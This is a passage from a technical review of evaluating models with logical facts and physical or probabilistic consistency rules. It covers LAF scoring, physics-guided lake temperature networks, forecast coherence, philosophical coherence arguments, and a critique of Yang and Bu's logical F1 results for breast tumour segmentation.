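The 2020 formulas take one kind of fact from each of two targets. *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* generalises the scoring to any number of targets and gives two versions of it.

In one version, the evaluator scores the prediction against each target and then combines the scores. Each fact in a target gets a value of 1 if the prediction satisfies it, 0 if the prediction violates it and 0.5 if nobody can tell. The score *S*ₙ for target *n* is the lowest value among its facts, so one violation reduces it to 0. The evaluator then combines the targets in two ways. The strict way takes the highest *S*ₙ, and the lenient way computes 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)…(1 − *S*ₙ), which treats the scores like independent chances that at least one target is satisfied. The final score is

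[λ × strict + (1 − λ) × lenient] × *C* × (1 − γ*K*).

Here λ sets the balance between the two combinations. *C* is the coverage, the share of facts that the evaluator could decide, averaged over the targets. *K* is the share of mutually exclusive pairs of facts that the prediction satisfies at the same time, and γ sets the penalty for that. (A single definite prediction can't satisfy two requirements that really exclude each other, so a penalty here suggests that something is wrong with the facts or the way the evaluator checks them.)

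Suppose there are two targets with four facts each. A prediction satisfies all four facts in target A. In target B it satisfies two, violates one, and leaves one unknown. Target A scores 1 and target B scores 0, so both combinations give 1. The coverage is the average of 4/4 and 3/4, which makes the final score 0.875. If the prediction had satisfied the fact it violated, target B would have scored 0.5, but both combinations would still give 1 and the final score would be the same. The violation therefore has no effect on the final score, while the unknown fact lowers it by an eighth even though it is not the model's fault. Taking the lowest value also makes this version unsuitable for facts about single pixels, since one wrong pixel would reduce a target's score to 0.

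The other version first merges the targets into the single one described earlier, which is 0.5 wherever the targets disagree. For the bacteria, the known and undecided pixels are then the same as in the original study.

The evaluator instead gives a prediction 1 point for each pixel where it fits every target, 0 where it fits none and 0.5 anywhere else, then averages the points. The model in the 100-pixel example would get 45 points for the known negatives, 18 for the known positives and 15 for the undecided region, or 78%. A model that got every known pixel right would score only 85%, because an undecided pixel earns at most half a point. A model that marked nothing would score 65%, although its logical F1 would be zero. On the real patches, target two marks only 0.5% of the pixels, so a blank output would lose very few points. Averaging therefore has the problem with small targets that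 F1 is meant to avoid.

The merged version also loses detail when there are many targets. A prediction gets 0.5 whether it fits one target out of ten or nine. The paper recommends scoring the targets separately to find where a model fails, and merging them to compare models quickly.

### How often and how far a prediction breaks a rule

A pixel is either marked or not, but a predicted temperature can break a physical rule slightly or badly. The evaluator can therefore measure both the rate of violations and their size. Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, did this for models that predict the water temperature at each depth of a lake. They used the rule that the density of the water must not fall with depth. A standard formula gives the density ρ, in kilograms per cubic metre, of fresh water at temperature *T* in degrees Celsius:

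ρ = 1000 × [1 − (*T* + 288.9414)(*T* − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (*T* + 68.12963))]

For each pair of neighbouring depths, the evaluator subtracts the density at the lower depth from the density at the upper one to get Δ. A positive Δ is a violation. The size of the violations is the average of max(0, Δ) over all pairs of depths and all days. Pairs that obey the rule count as zero, so a large margin in one place can't offset a violation in another. Karpatne and colleagues measured the violation rate as the share of days on which the predictions broke the rule.

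Suppose a model predicts 18°C at four metres, 15°C at five, 17°C at six and 12°C at seven. Only the step from five to six metres breaks the rule, with a density difference of 0.32 kilograms per cubic metre. The average violation size over the three steps is 0.11 kilograms per cubic metre. The violation rate is one in three when counted by step but 100% when counted by day, because the example's only day contains a violation, so figures from studies that count differently are not comparable.

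The size of a violation is also a poor guide to the temperature error, because the density of water hardly changes with temperature near 4°C. If a model puts water at 25°C directly below water at 24°C, the violation is 0.25 kilograms per cubic metre. If it puts water at 5°C directly below water at 4°C, the violation is only 0.008, about a thirtieth as large, even though both profiles are wrong by about a degree.

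The main advantage of these measures is that they don't require temperature measurements. For Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, Karpatne and colleagues had 7,072 measurements from 35 years, but they could check the density rule at 299,796 points on a regular grid of depths and dates. For Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, they had 13,543 measurements and could check the rule at 662,781 points.

They compared four main models. The first was a conventional simulation of the lake's physics. The second was a plain neural network that predicted temperature from the weather, the date and the depth. The third was a network that also received the simulation's output. The fourth, the full physics-guided network, received the same inputs as the third and was also penalized during training for violating the density rule. The table gives each model's root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that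 gives large mistakes more weight, on measured temperatures that the models had not trained on.

| Model | RMSE, Mille Lacs | Days with violations, Mille Lacs | RMSE, Mendota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation | 1.69°C | Almost none | 2.77°C |
| Plain network | 1.18°C | About 73% | 2.07°C |
| Network with simulation output | Below 1.18°C | About 72% | 1.93°C |
| Physics-guided network | 0.73°C | Close to none | 1.79°C |

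The simulation almost never broke the rule, but it had larger errors than the plain network, which broke it on most days. An evaluator who ranked these two by violations alone would choose the less accurate one.

The violations did expose errors that comparison with the measurements did not. On 2 October 2012, Mille Lacs had readings from only three depths, and the network with the simulation output came close to all three. Below six metres, however, its predicted density began to fall. At least one of the predictions had to be wrong, even though nobody had measured the temperature there.

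The physics-guided network's low violation rate is as circular as the result for the bacteria, because the network was trained to avoid violations on the same grid of points. But Karpatne and colleagues also tested the network against measured temperatures. On Mendota, adding the simulation output reduced the error by 0.14°C, and adding the penalty reduced it by another 0.14°C, so learning the rule did make the network more accurate. The benefit depended on the amount of data. When the team cut the training set for Mille Lacs from 3,000 measurements to 800, the network with the penalty still broke the rule far less often than the one without it, but their errors were about the same.

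### Lake models since 2017

*Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018) next used a recurrent network, which carries information from one day to the next, and added the conservation of heat as a second rule. The paper counted density violations per date and depth, so its rates are not comparable with the 73% above. On Lake Mendota, the physics simulation had an error of 2.65°C and a violation rate of 0.005. A plain network without memory had 1.88°C and 0.19, and a plain recurrent network had 1.60°C and 0.20. Memory therefore made the predictions more accurate but no more consistent with physics. The physics-guided recurrent network did better than both plain networks on both measures, with 1.48°C and 0.07.

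In *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019) found that consistency learned through a penalty was fragile. To estimate a network's uncertainty, they ran it 100 times for each input while randomly switching off parts of it (Monte Carlo dropout). They counted violations between neighbouring depths in the individual runs, ignoring density differences below 0.00001 kilograms per cubic metre, equivalent at 15°C to a temperature difference of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Without a tolerance, rounding errors would count as violations in a well-mixed lake, where density is the same at every depth.

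On Lake Mendota, the plain network broke the rule in 32% of cases and the network trained with a penalty in 34%. The penalty taught the network to obey the rule only when all its parts were working. Daw and colleagues therefore built the rule into the network's structure. Their network predicts how much the density increases from each depth to the next, and it can't output a negative value. A final stage converts density to temperature. This network broke the rule in only 1% of cases.

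Its individual runs also had a lower error, 2.09°C against 2.25°C for the plain network. But when Daw and colleagues averaged the 100 runs, both networks had an error of 1.63°C, even though the plain network's averages still broke the rule 10% of the time. On a smaller reservoir in Virginia, the new structure did reduce the error of the averages, from 2.27°C to 1.88°C. For a network like this, the violation rate is mainly a check that the programmers built the rule in correctly, and is no longer evidence that the network has learned anything about lakes.

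*Physics-Guided Foundation Model for Scientific Discovery* (2025) extended the approach to 117 lakes in the American Midwest and to dissolved oxygen as well as temperature. Its energy rule compares the predicted change in a lake's heat, Δ*U*, with the net heat gain expected from the weather data, *F*. The size of a violation is max(0, |Δ*U* − *F*| − τ), where τ is a tolerance for errors in the weather data and for small heat flows that the calculation leaves out. If the predicted temperatures imply a gain of 42 megajoules per square metre on a day when the weather data imply 30, and the tolerance is 5, the violation is 7. A larger tolerance causes fewer false alarms but misses more real errors.

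In summer, the plain recurrent network had an error of 3.84°C, and adding the physics penalties alone reduced it only to 3.58°C. Training the network first on simulated lakes, without penalties, reduced the error to 2.00°C, and doing both reduced it to 1.95°C. Most of the improvement came from the simulated data. The paper also plots each model's error against its physical inconsistency, and the full model does best on both. It leaves the physics simulations out of the plot because their inconsistency is zero by design, although their summer error was 2.80°C.

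The most recent work uses a physical law to test a model that was not penalized for breaking it. *LakeFM* (Neog, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on data from many real and simulated lakes, with variables ranging from temperature to oxygen and algae. It then measured the model's inversion rate, the average number of times per day that the model predicted warmer water below colder water in summer. On 100 simulated lakes that the model had not seen, it had a lower inversion rate than Chronos 2, a general-purpose forecasting model, in a large majority of cases.

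This avoids the circularity of training a model to obey a rule and then scoring it on that rule. But LakeFM had learned from simulations that obey the law, and the test lakes were simulated too, so it had seen many profiles of the right shape. Chronos 2 had no such specialised training in lakes. The low inversion rate shows that LakeFM learned the pattern from examples without being given the rule. Neog and colleagues used measurements from real lakes as evidence of accuracy. On four of five lakes that were not in the training data, LakeFM had a lower error than Chronos 2 and the other forecasting models in that comparison.

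## What a violation proves and what a pass leaves open

If the truth obeys a rule and a model's predictions break it, at least one of the predictions is wrong. Predictions that obey the rule may still be wrong. For example, if a calm lake is 20°C at the surface and 12°C at the bottom, a model that predicts 9°C at every depth obeys the rule that density must not fall with depth, but all its temperatures are wrong.

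Fluri and colleagues point out that a violation often leaves open which prediction is wrong. When a model predicts 15°C at a depth of five metres and 17°C at six, the first temperature may be too low, the second too high, or both may be wrong. Only a rule about a single output, such as one about a pixel outside the pathologist's polygon, shows which prediction is wrong.

The argument also works for a tumour margin that has no exact position, as long as every defensible outline obeys the rule.

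One violation proves that a model is sometimes wrong, but passes can't prove that it never breaks the rule unless the evaluator tests every possible input. A mathematical proof may also be impractical. Fluri and colleagues note that proving a model consistent under small malicious changes to its input is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. In practice, evaluators test a sample. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no violation, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of such cases, but this doesn't limit how often the model is wrong.

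A pass can still be evidence that an answer is right, and its strength depends on what share of the errors the rule catches. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a hard rule catches 60 of them. Of the 940 answers that pass, 140 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 15%. If the rule caught 180 of the wrong answers, only 20 of the 820 that pass would be wrong, or 2.4%. To find out what share a rule catches, the evaluator needs some wrong answers identified by other means.

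### How much error a violation guarantees

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two equivalent forms, and the model answers the two forms differently for 20 of them. Exactly one answer in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers, or 10%, are errors. In the other 80 pairs the answers match, so both are right or both are wrong, which adds between 0 and 160 errors. The model's error rate is therefore between 10% and 90%.

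If the answers differ at rate *d*, the average error is at least *d*/2 and at most 1 − *d*/2. A model that never contradicts itself (*d* = 0) could have any error rate from 0 to 100%. The test determines a model's accuracy only if the model contradicts itself every time, because it must then be right exactly half the time.

The lower limit on the error rate is guaranteed only if the questions in each pair are equivalent. If up to 3 of the 100 pairs are not, only 17 of the 20 contradictions are certain to contain an error, and the limit falls to 8.5%. Asking each question in more forms can raise the limit. If a model answers yes to three of five equivalent forms and no to the other two, at least two answers are wrong, and three are wrong if the correct answer is no.

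The same reasoning works for quantities. If the shortest-path program returns 34 in one direction and 38 in the other, in a network where every link runs both ways, the two errors add up to at least 4, so at least one of the lengths is off by 2 or more. More generally, the true answer obeys the rule, so the error is at least the distance from the prediction to the nearest answer that obeys it. For the lake model that predicts 15°C above 17°C, the nearest profile that obeys the density rule is 16°C at both depths, so the model must be wrong by at least 1°C at one of them.

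This measures the violation in degrees, so it doesn't shrink near 4°C as a violation measured in density does. But the guaranteed error can be far below the actual error, and it is zero for the model that predicts 9°C everywhere.

### When the facts contain errors

A logical fact such as "pixels outside this polygon are not bacteria" has exceptions, so some counted violations are not errors. An evaluator can allow for these by subtracting the largest number of exceptions that could exist. Suppose a model marks LFP pixels outside the polygons, where pathologists overlooked at most *e* pixels of bacteria. Then at least LFP − *e* of the marked pixels are false positives. Similarly, if the model leaves LFN of the specks' pixels in target two unmarked, and at most *f* of the specks' pixels are not bacteria, it has missed at least LFN − *f* pixels of bacteria.

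In the *Helicobacter* experiment, the network trained on polygons marked an average of 1,550 pixels per image outside them, and the network trained on target two marked 348. If pathologists had overlooked 50 pixels of bacteria per image, the networks would still have at least 1,500 and 298 false positives outside the polygons. The first network would have fewer than the second only if pathologists had overlooked more than 1,202 pixels per image, the difference between the two counts. That is nearly as many as the 1,306 pixels that target two marks inside the polygons, which is hard to believe, so we can trust that the first network has more false positives outside them. This comparison doesn't count false positives inside the polygons.

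The number of missed bacteria pixels is less certain. The network trained on polygons left 530 of target two's pixels unmarked, and the network trained on both targets left 439. If 80% of target two's pixels are correct, about 261 per image are not bacteria. The first network then missed between 269 and 530 pixels of real bacteria in target two, and the second missed between 178 and 439. Because the networks differ by only 91 pixels and target two may contain 261 incorrect ones, the network with the worse logical recall could be the one that missed fewer pixels of real bacteria.

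### Incoherent probabilities

One event can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, but a set of forecasts can still break the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 70% chance and "not A" a 50% chance. Exactly one of them will happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, not 120%. Forecasts that break these laws are called incoherent.

The traditional argument against incoherence is about betting. Someone who acted on these forecasts would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A happens, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whether or not A happens, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) objected that a sure loss shows only that incoherent beliefs are imprudent. Joyce wanted to show that they are also less accurate than they could be, and built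 on a result that Bruno de Finetti had proved for squared errors.

The penalties in the table are the Brier score's squared gaps, added up over the two forecasts.

| Forecasts for A and not-A | Penalty if A happens | Penalty if A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the penalty by 0.02 whether or not A happens. The forecaster can make this improvement without knowing anything about A.

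A graph shows why. If the forecasts are plotted as (0.7, 0.5), the two possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The nearest point on that line is (0.6, 0.4), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to either outcome is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that outcome. Moving to (0.6, 0.4) therefore reduces the squared distance to both outcomes by 0.02. For any two forecasts that add up to 1 + *s*, the reduction is *s*²/2.

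Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved this for any finite list of events and a wide class of penalties. Their theorem has two parts:

- For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The events can be related in any way. In one example, a forecaster gives 95% to an event E and 55% to an event F that must happen if E does. Moving both forecasts to 75% lowers the penalty from 0.205 to 0.125 if both happen, from 1.105 to 0.625 if only F happens, and from 1.205 to 1.125 if neither does.

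The proof extends the picture of the line. Each possible outcome is a point, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these points, so they fill a shape with the outcomes at its corners. Predd and colleagues showed that every penalty in their class shares the property of squared distance that the proof needs. If a forecast lies outside the shape, the nearest point inside it is closer to every corner than the forecast is.

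That class consists of proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the lowest expected penalty for stating what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a squared penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.2425 for saying 65%. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, so exaggerating would lower the penalty. The theorem can fail for such a penalty. Forecasts of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for not-A have a total penalty of 0.8 if A happens and 1.2 if it doesn't. The coherent forecasts 0.6 and 0.4 have the same totals, and no coherent pair has a lower total in both cases.

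Predd and colleagues also assumed that the penalty is continuous and that it is the sum of separate scores for each event. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, reports that later work showed the second assumption to be unnecessary. Pruss then replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that this condition cannot be weakened further.

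The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast beats an incoherent one, but not that every coherent forecast does. If A doesn't happen, the coherent pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 1.62, more than twice the 0.74 of the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5. Coherence also can't rank two coherent forecasters, because by the second part of the theorem each does better in some outcome. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite 50% passes this test without knowing anything about the events.

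The size of the guaranteed saving is itself useful, and the arbitrage measure of inconsistency between forecasts builds on it. But the saving is often a small part of the total error. In the example, removing the incoherence saves 0.02 out of a penalty of at least 0.34. The rest of the penalty depends on how much the forecaster knows about A.

### Agreement and truth in philosophy

Philosophers have asked more broadly whether statements that fit together well are more likely to be true. They use "coherence" to mean that statements support or agree with one another, not that probabilities obey the laws of probability. Erik Olsson reviews the results in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

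In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, because false witnesses would be unlikely to choose the same lie. He thought this works only if each witness has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence alone is enough.

Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, including John. Each witness has a one-in-six chance of having seen the culprit, and otherwise names one of the ten at random. A witness then names the culprit 25% of the time and any particular innocent suspect 8.3% of the time, so each independent report that names John triples the odds that he did it. Those odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. One report raises the probability to 25%, two raise it to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%.

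If the witnesses had seen nothing, each would name John 10% of the time whether or not he did it. Each report would multiply the odds by one, so the probability that he did it would stay at 10% however many witnesses agreed. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved the general result that if reports are independent given whether a claim is true, and no single report changes the claim's probability, all the reports together don't change it either. Lewis was therefore right that agreement can strengthen credibility only if the reports already have some.

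Independence matters just as much. If the second witness only repeats the first, the probability stays at 25%. Asking one model the same question in four ways doesn't produce four independent witnesses, and models trained on similar data may not be independent either. A rule from physics is better evidence in both respects, because scientists have tested it separately and it doesn't depend on the model's training data.

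Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even when the sources are credible and independent and everything else is equal. They found pairs of sets, each with three statements, where one set is more probable if the sources are unreliable and the other is more probable if they are reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, it is therefore the less probable one at some level of reliability.

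Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 using only two witnesses who make the same claim. The table illustrates it with the suspects, giving the probability that John is guilty after two witnesses have named him from a list of either two or ten suspects.

| Chance that a witness saw the culprit | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 66% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 93% |

Tomoji Shogenji proposed a well-known measure of coherence that divides the probability that all the statements are true by what that probability would be if they were unrelated. It gives agreement on one of two suspects a coherence of 2 and agreement on one of ten a coherence of 10, because the second agreement is more striking. But when the witnesses are unreliable, the second agreement is less likely to be true. A measure with the opposite ranking would fail when the witnesses are reliable. Another measure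 divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. It avoids the mistake only because it gives both cases the same coherence, 1.

Critics have questioned the conditions of these proofs. Olsson's proof holds the witnesses' reliability fixed but lets the claim's initial probability vary, as it does between a list of two suspects and a list of ten. Bovens and Hartmann hold both fixed, so the objection to varying the initial probability doesn't affect their result. Some philosophers would hold more fixed, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that with enough conditions, coherence would lead to truth by definition. Huemer later proposed different definitions of independence and of a worthless report. Under these definitions, agreement between individually worthless reports can raise a claim's probability, but Huemer didn't show that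 it must.

Other philosophers accept the proofs and defend a weaker link. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence makes truth more probable, though the increase may be small. Olsson and Schubert, in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007), found that coherence, on Shogenji's measure and several others, indicates that the sources are reliable in the simplest kind of case. If each witness has a one-in-six chance of having seen the culprit, agreement on one of ten suspects raises that chance from 17% to 33%, while agreement on one of two raises it only to 19%. Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence indicates reliability in general.

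In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) simulated random sets of two to seven statements and tested whether four measures of coherence could distinguish sets of entirely true statements from the rest. They reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen set of true statements gets a higher coherence score than a randomly chosen set with at least one false statement. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the four measures averaged roughly 0.56 to 0.72, so coherence was a useful but weak sign of truth.

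Hartmann and Trpin note that fairy tales are highly coherent, so they gave every statement in their simulation a true piece of evidence that made it more probable, though the statement could still be false. Their result therefore applies to a model whose individual predictions already have some support, and it gives no reason to trust a model merely because its predictions fit together.

*Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* by Shogenji describes a simple model that explains why coherence may add nothing. In that model, the final probability of a hypothesis depends only on its initial probability and the separate strength of each piece of evidence. The calculation for the suspects likewise used the number of suspects and the reliability of each witness, and needed no measure of how well the reports fit together.

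### The four theorems behind LAF

Yang offers a theoretical case for the logical assessment formula in the form of four theorems:

1. LAF's metrics can reflect the logical rationality of a prediction.
2. The overall score computed from these metrics can reflect a method's performance "from the logical point of view".
3. If the score is small enough, it can reflect the method's true performance reasonably.
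4. If the score is large enough, it can't reflect the method's true performance confidently.

The proofs of Theorems 3 and 4 don't derive their results from how the scores work. If the theorems were sound, an evaluator could rely on low logical scores but would have to distrust high ones. This resembles the asymmetry between violations and passes, since a low score comes from many violations.

Each proof lists several premises of the form "if this, then that", replaces the statements with letters and links them with standard rules of logic. For example, "if *a* then *b*" and "if *b* then *c*" together imply "if *a* then *c*". The proof of Theorem 1 has 11 premises and the proof of Theorem 4 has three. The reasoning is valid, but that guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true.

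Two premises in Yang's proof of Theorem 4 together nearly repeat the theorem. The first is that a large score can't confidently produce a large true performance, and the second is that, if so, the score can't confidently reflect the true performance. If both premises said "can" instead of "can't", the same steps would prove the opposite. The theorems also don't define "small enough", "large enough", "reasonably" or "confidently", so an evaluator with a score of 60% can't tell which theorem applies.

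Yang and Bu use the same style of proof for the logical facts in their breast cancer study, but one of its premises can be false. They start from an outline with very high recall, which means it contains almost all of the tumour. From this they infer that tumour pixels outside the outline are rare, and then that a pixel outside the outline is most probably not tumour. But in an image of 10,000 pixels, of which 9,500 are tumour, an outline could cover 9,400 pixels and contain 95% of the tumour. It would miss 475 tumour pixels, so most of the 600 pixels outside it would be tumour despite the high recall. The inference is reasonable for an image that is mostly healthy tissue, but Yang and Bu don't state this condition in the proof.

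### True performance as a product

Theorems 3 and 4 both depend on a lemma that gives the true performance as a product:

true performance = logical score × performance from every other point of view

Yang reaches the lemma in three steps: true performance has a logical side and another side, the two sides are correlated, and a product can represent correlated quantities. For the last step, Yang cites a 1994 study of measurement methods in applied psychology. But a product is only one of many ways to combine two correlated quantities. An average would also work, and with an average, true performance could be fairly high even when the logical score is low.

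Yang states that the logical score is between 0 and 1 but gives no limit for the other factor. If that factor is also at most 1, the true performance can't exceed the logical score. A low logical score would then guarantee low true performance, but a high score would still allow any true performance up to that score. Theorems 3 and 4 make the most sense under this assumption.

True F1 can also be higher than logical F1. In the 100-pixel example, logical F1 was 83.7%, but true F1 would be 91.6% if the model were right about every undecided pixel. On the easier task in the breast cancer study, 4 of 20 models had a higher F1 against accurate labels than their logical F1, although the two scores came from different images.

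The lemma still fails if the other factor is allowed to exceed 1. Suppose an image has ten pixels, and the facts establish that one is positive and one is negative. A model gets both wrong, so its logical F1 is zero. The facts leave the other eight pixels undecided, but all eight are really positive, and the model marks them all as positive. It has eight true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so its true F1 is 88.9%. No factor multiplied by zero gives 88.9%. When the logical score is above zero, a suitable factor always exists, because it is the true score divided by the logical one. But then the lemma doesn't constrain the true score, which could be nine times the logical score or a ninth of it.

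### What remains of the theorems

Theorems 1 and 2 still hold as descriptions of what LAF computes. If the facts are mostly correct, the score measures logical rationality by definition, so this claim doesn't need an 11-premise proof.

The warning about high scores is often right because of the undecided region. A logical F1 of 83.7% was compatible with a true F1 as low as 49.3% because 30 of the 100 pixels were undecided. With the same logical counts but only two undecided pixels, the true F1 would be at least 80%. A high score can therefore be strong evidence if the facts cover nearly everything and have few exceptions. Theorem 4 rules this out because it is based only on the size of the score.

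A low score is informative when the undecided region can't contain enough correct predictions to make up for the known errors. The *Helicobacter* baseline had a logical F1 of 42.7%, with 776 logical true positives, 1,550 false positives and 530 false negatives per image. If the facts are correct, these 2,080 errors are real. To reach a true F1 of 90%, the network would need 9,360 true positives, 8,584 of them bacteria pixels in the undecided region. That is more than six times the number of pixels marked in target two. If target two contains a reasonable share of the bacteria, the baseline's true F1 is well below 90%. This argument needs no lemma, but it needs a rough estimate of how many bacteria there are.

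Yang goes further, claiming that comparing small enough scores can show which method is truly better. Even the lemma wouldn't support this, because the other factor can differ between methods. If two methods have logical scores of 0.3 and 0.4 and other factors of 0.9 and 0.5, their true scores are 0.27 and 0.20, so the method with the lower logical score is better.

The same reversal can happen with F1 scores. Suppose an image has 20 known positives, 50 known negatives and 30 undecided pixels that are all positive. Both models wrongly mark 10 of the known negatives as positive. Model A finds six of the known positives and marks nothing in the undecided region, while model B finds four and marks the whole region. Their logical F1 scores are 33% and 24%, but their true F1 scores are 18% and 72%.

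Yang turns the last two theorems into practical advice by treating small scores as difficult tasks and large scores as easy ones. On that reading, LAF should work much like an ordinary evaluation on a difficult task but not on an easy one. However, the size of a score also depends on the model and on how many facts the evaluator has. In Yang and Bu's study, ten of the models had an average logical F1 of 81% on the task that pathologists considered harder, compared with 79% and 78% for the two groups of models on the easier task. According to the theorems, which are about score size, the scores on the harder task should have been less trustworthy.

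Yang and Bu relied on pathologists to say which task was harder, and they concede that they cannot measure the difficulty of a new task. An evaluator can still count the undecided pixels and estimate how many facts are wrong. Those two numbers bound the true F1 on any task, easy or hard.

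## Checking the score against a labelled sample

Undecided pixels and wrong facts often leave the limits on a model's true F1 too wide to show which of two models is better. An evaluator who can get careful labels for some cases can compute both the logical and the true scores of several models and check whether the scores agree. Yang and Bu did this for breast tumours in 2024.

### Twenty models and two tasks

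Outlining tumour was easier in biopsies from before treatment than in the tissue surgeons removed after treatment, where the task was to outline whatever tumour remained.

For each task, the team trained 20 models, two with each of ten methods: ordinary training and nine published methods for learning from noisy labels. The ten models in the rough-outline family learned only from the pathologists' rough outlines. The ten in the two-target family learned from two targets per image, the pathologist's outline and the output of a network trained on the other pathologist's outlines.

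The images were 256 × 256 pixel patches. *One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning with Diverse Noisy Samples* gives the training numbers, and Yang and Bu give the rest.

| Patches | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Training, generous outlines | 992 | 2,944 |
| Training, cautious outlines | 142 | 1,431 |
| Logical score, generous outlines | 248 | 736 |
| Logical score, cautious outlines | 36 | 358 |
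| Careful labels | 158 | 242 |

The logical and true scores therefore came from different patches. The carefully labelled patches came from only 19 slides for the easier task and 12 for the harder one. Yang and Bu's true scores are identical to those the training paper had already reported for half of these patches, so they were calculated from 79 and 121 patches, not the full 158 and 242. The team had used the other half to choose which version of each model to test.

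Both tasks had one patch for the logical score for every four training patches, which suggests that the team set aside a fifth of the roughly labelled patches for the logical test. If they split the patches individually rather than by slide, the models may have trained on other parts of the slides used in the logical test, which would make that test easier than the true one.

"True" F1 here means only agreement with a careful outline of the tumour. The training paper describes these labels as only "relatively" free of noise, and a second careful pathologist might have drawn the margin elsewhere.

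### A missed improvement and a found one

The table gives each family's average F1 as a percentage. The P-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the families didn't really differ.

| Task and score | Rough outlines | Two targets | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, logical F1 | 78.91 | 78.04 | 0.372 |
| Easier, true F1 | 72.90 | 77.76 | Below 0.001 |
| Harder, logical F1 | 69.53 | 81.39 | Below 0.001 |
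| Harder, true F1 | 58.30 | 69.37 | Below 0.001 |

On the harder task, the two-target family was about 11 or 12 points ahead on both scores. On the easier task, training on two targets raised true F1 by nearly five points, but the logical score didn't reflect the improvement.

Comparing the two versions of each training method makes the failure look worse. On the easier task, the two-target version had the higher true F1 in all ten pairs, by 2.6 to 7.4 points, but the logical score ranked the rough-outline version higher in eight of them. On the harder task, both scores ranked the two-target version higher in every pair.

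An evaluator with only logical scores would have picked a poor model for the easier task. The rough-outline model with the highest logical F1, 82.24, had a true F1 of 72.73, which ranked 17th of the 20 models, while the best model's true F1 was 78.77. On the harder task, the model with the highest logical F1 also had the highest true F1.

The logical scores failed on the easier task, even though they were closer to the true scores there than on the harder task. On the easier task, logical F1 was on average 6.0 points above true F1 for the rough-outline family and 0.3 points above it for the two-target family. On the harder task, it was 11.2 and 12.0 points too high, respectively. An error of 11 or 12 points makes logical F1 useless as an estimate of true F1, but hardly affects a comparison if both families have it. On the easier task, the errors were smaller but unequal, and the difference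 between them was larger than the real improvement.

The P-values treat the ten methods in a family as separate observations, although all ten models used the same network design, training images and test patches. A low P-value therefore suggests that an eleventh training method would probably show the same gap, but it is much weaker evidence that slides from other patients would.

### How well the rankings agree

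A rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. Yang and Bu compared only family averages, but their tables give every model's scores, and the training paper gives true scores for the other half of the carefully labelled patches. The Spearman rank correlations below were calculated for this report from those tables.

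| Models | Logical and true F1, test half | Logical and true F1, other half | True F1 on the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, all 20 | −0.03 | −0.17 | 0.90 |
| Easier, rough outlines | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Easier, two targets | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Harder, all 20 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Harder, rough outlines | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Harder, two targets | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The 0.91 correlation for the harder task is weaker evidence for the logical score than it looks. Every two-target model beat every rough-outline model on both scores, which alone would produce an average correlation of 0.75 even if the logical score ordered the models within each family at random. Most of the 0.91 therefore comes from one large difference between two ways of training, which the logical score correctly reflected.

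On the easier task, the logical score correlated somewhat with results on the labelled sample within each family, but the correlation disappears when the families are combined. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of two groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. The logical score was about six points too high for the rough-outline family, enough to place its models among better ones from the other family.

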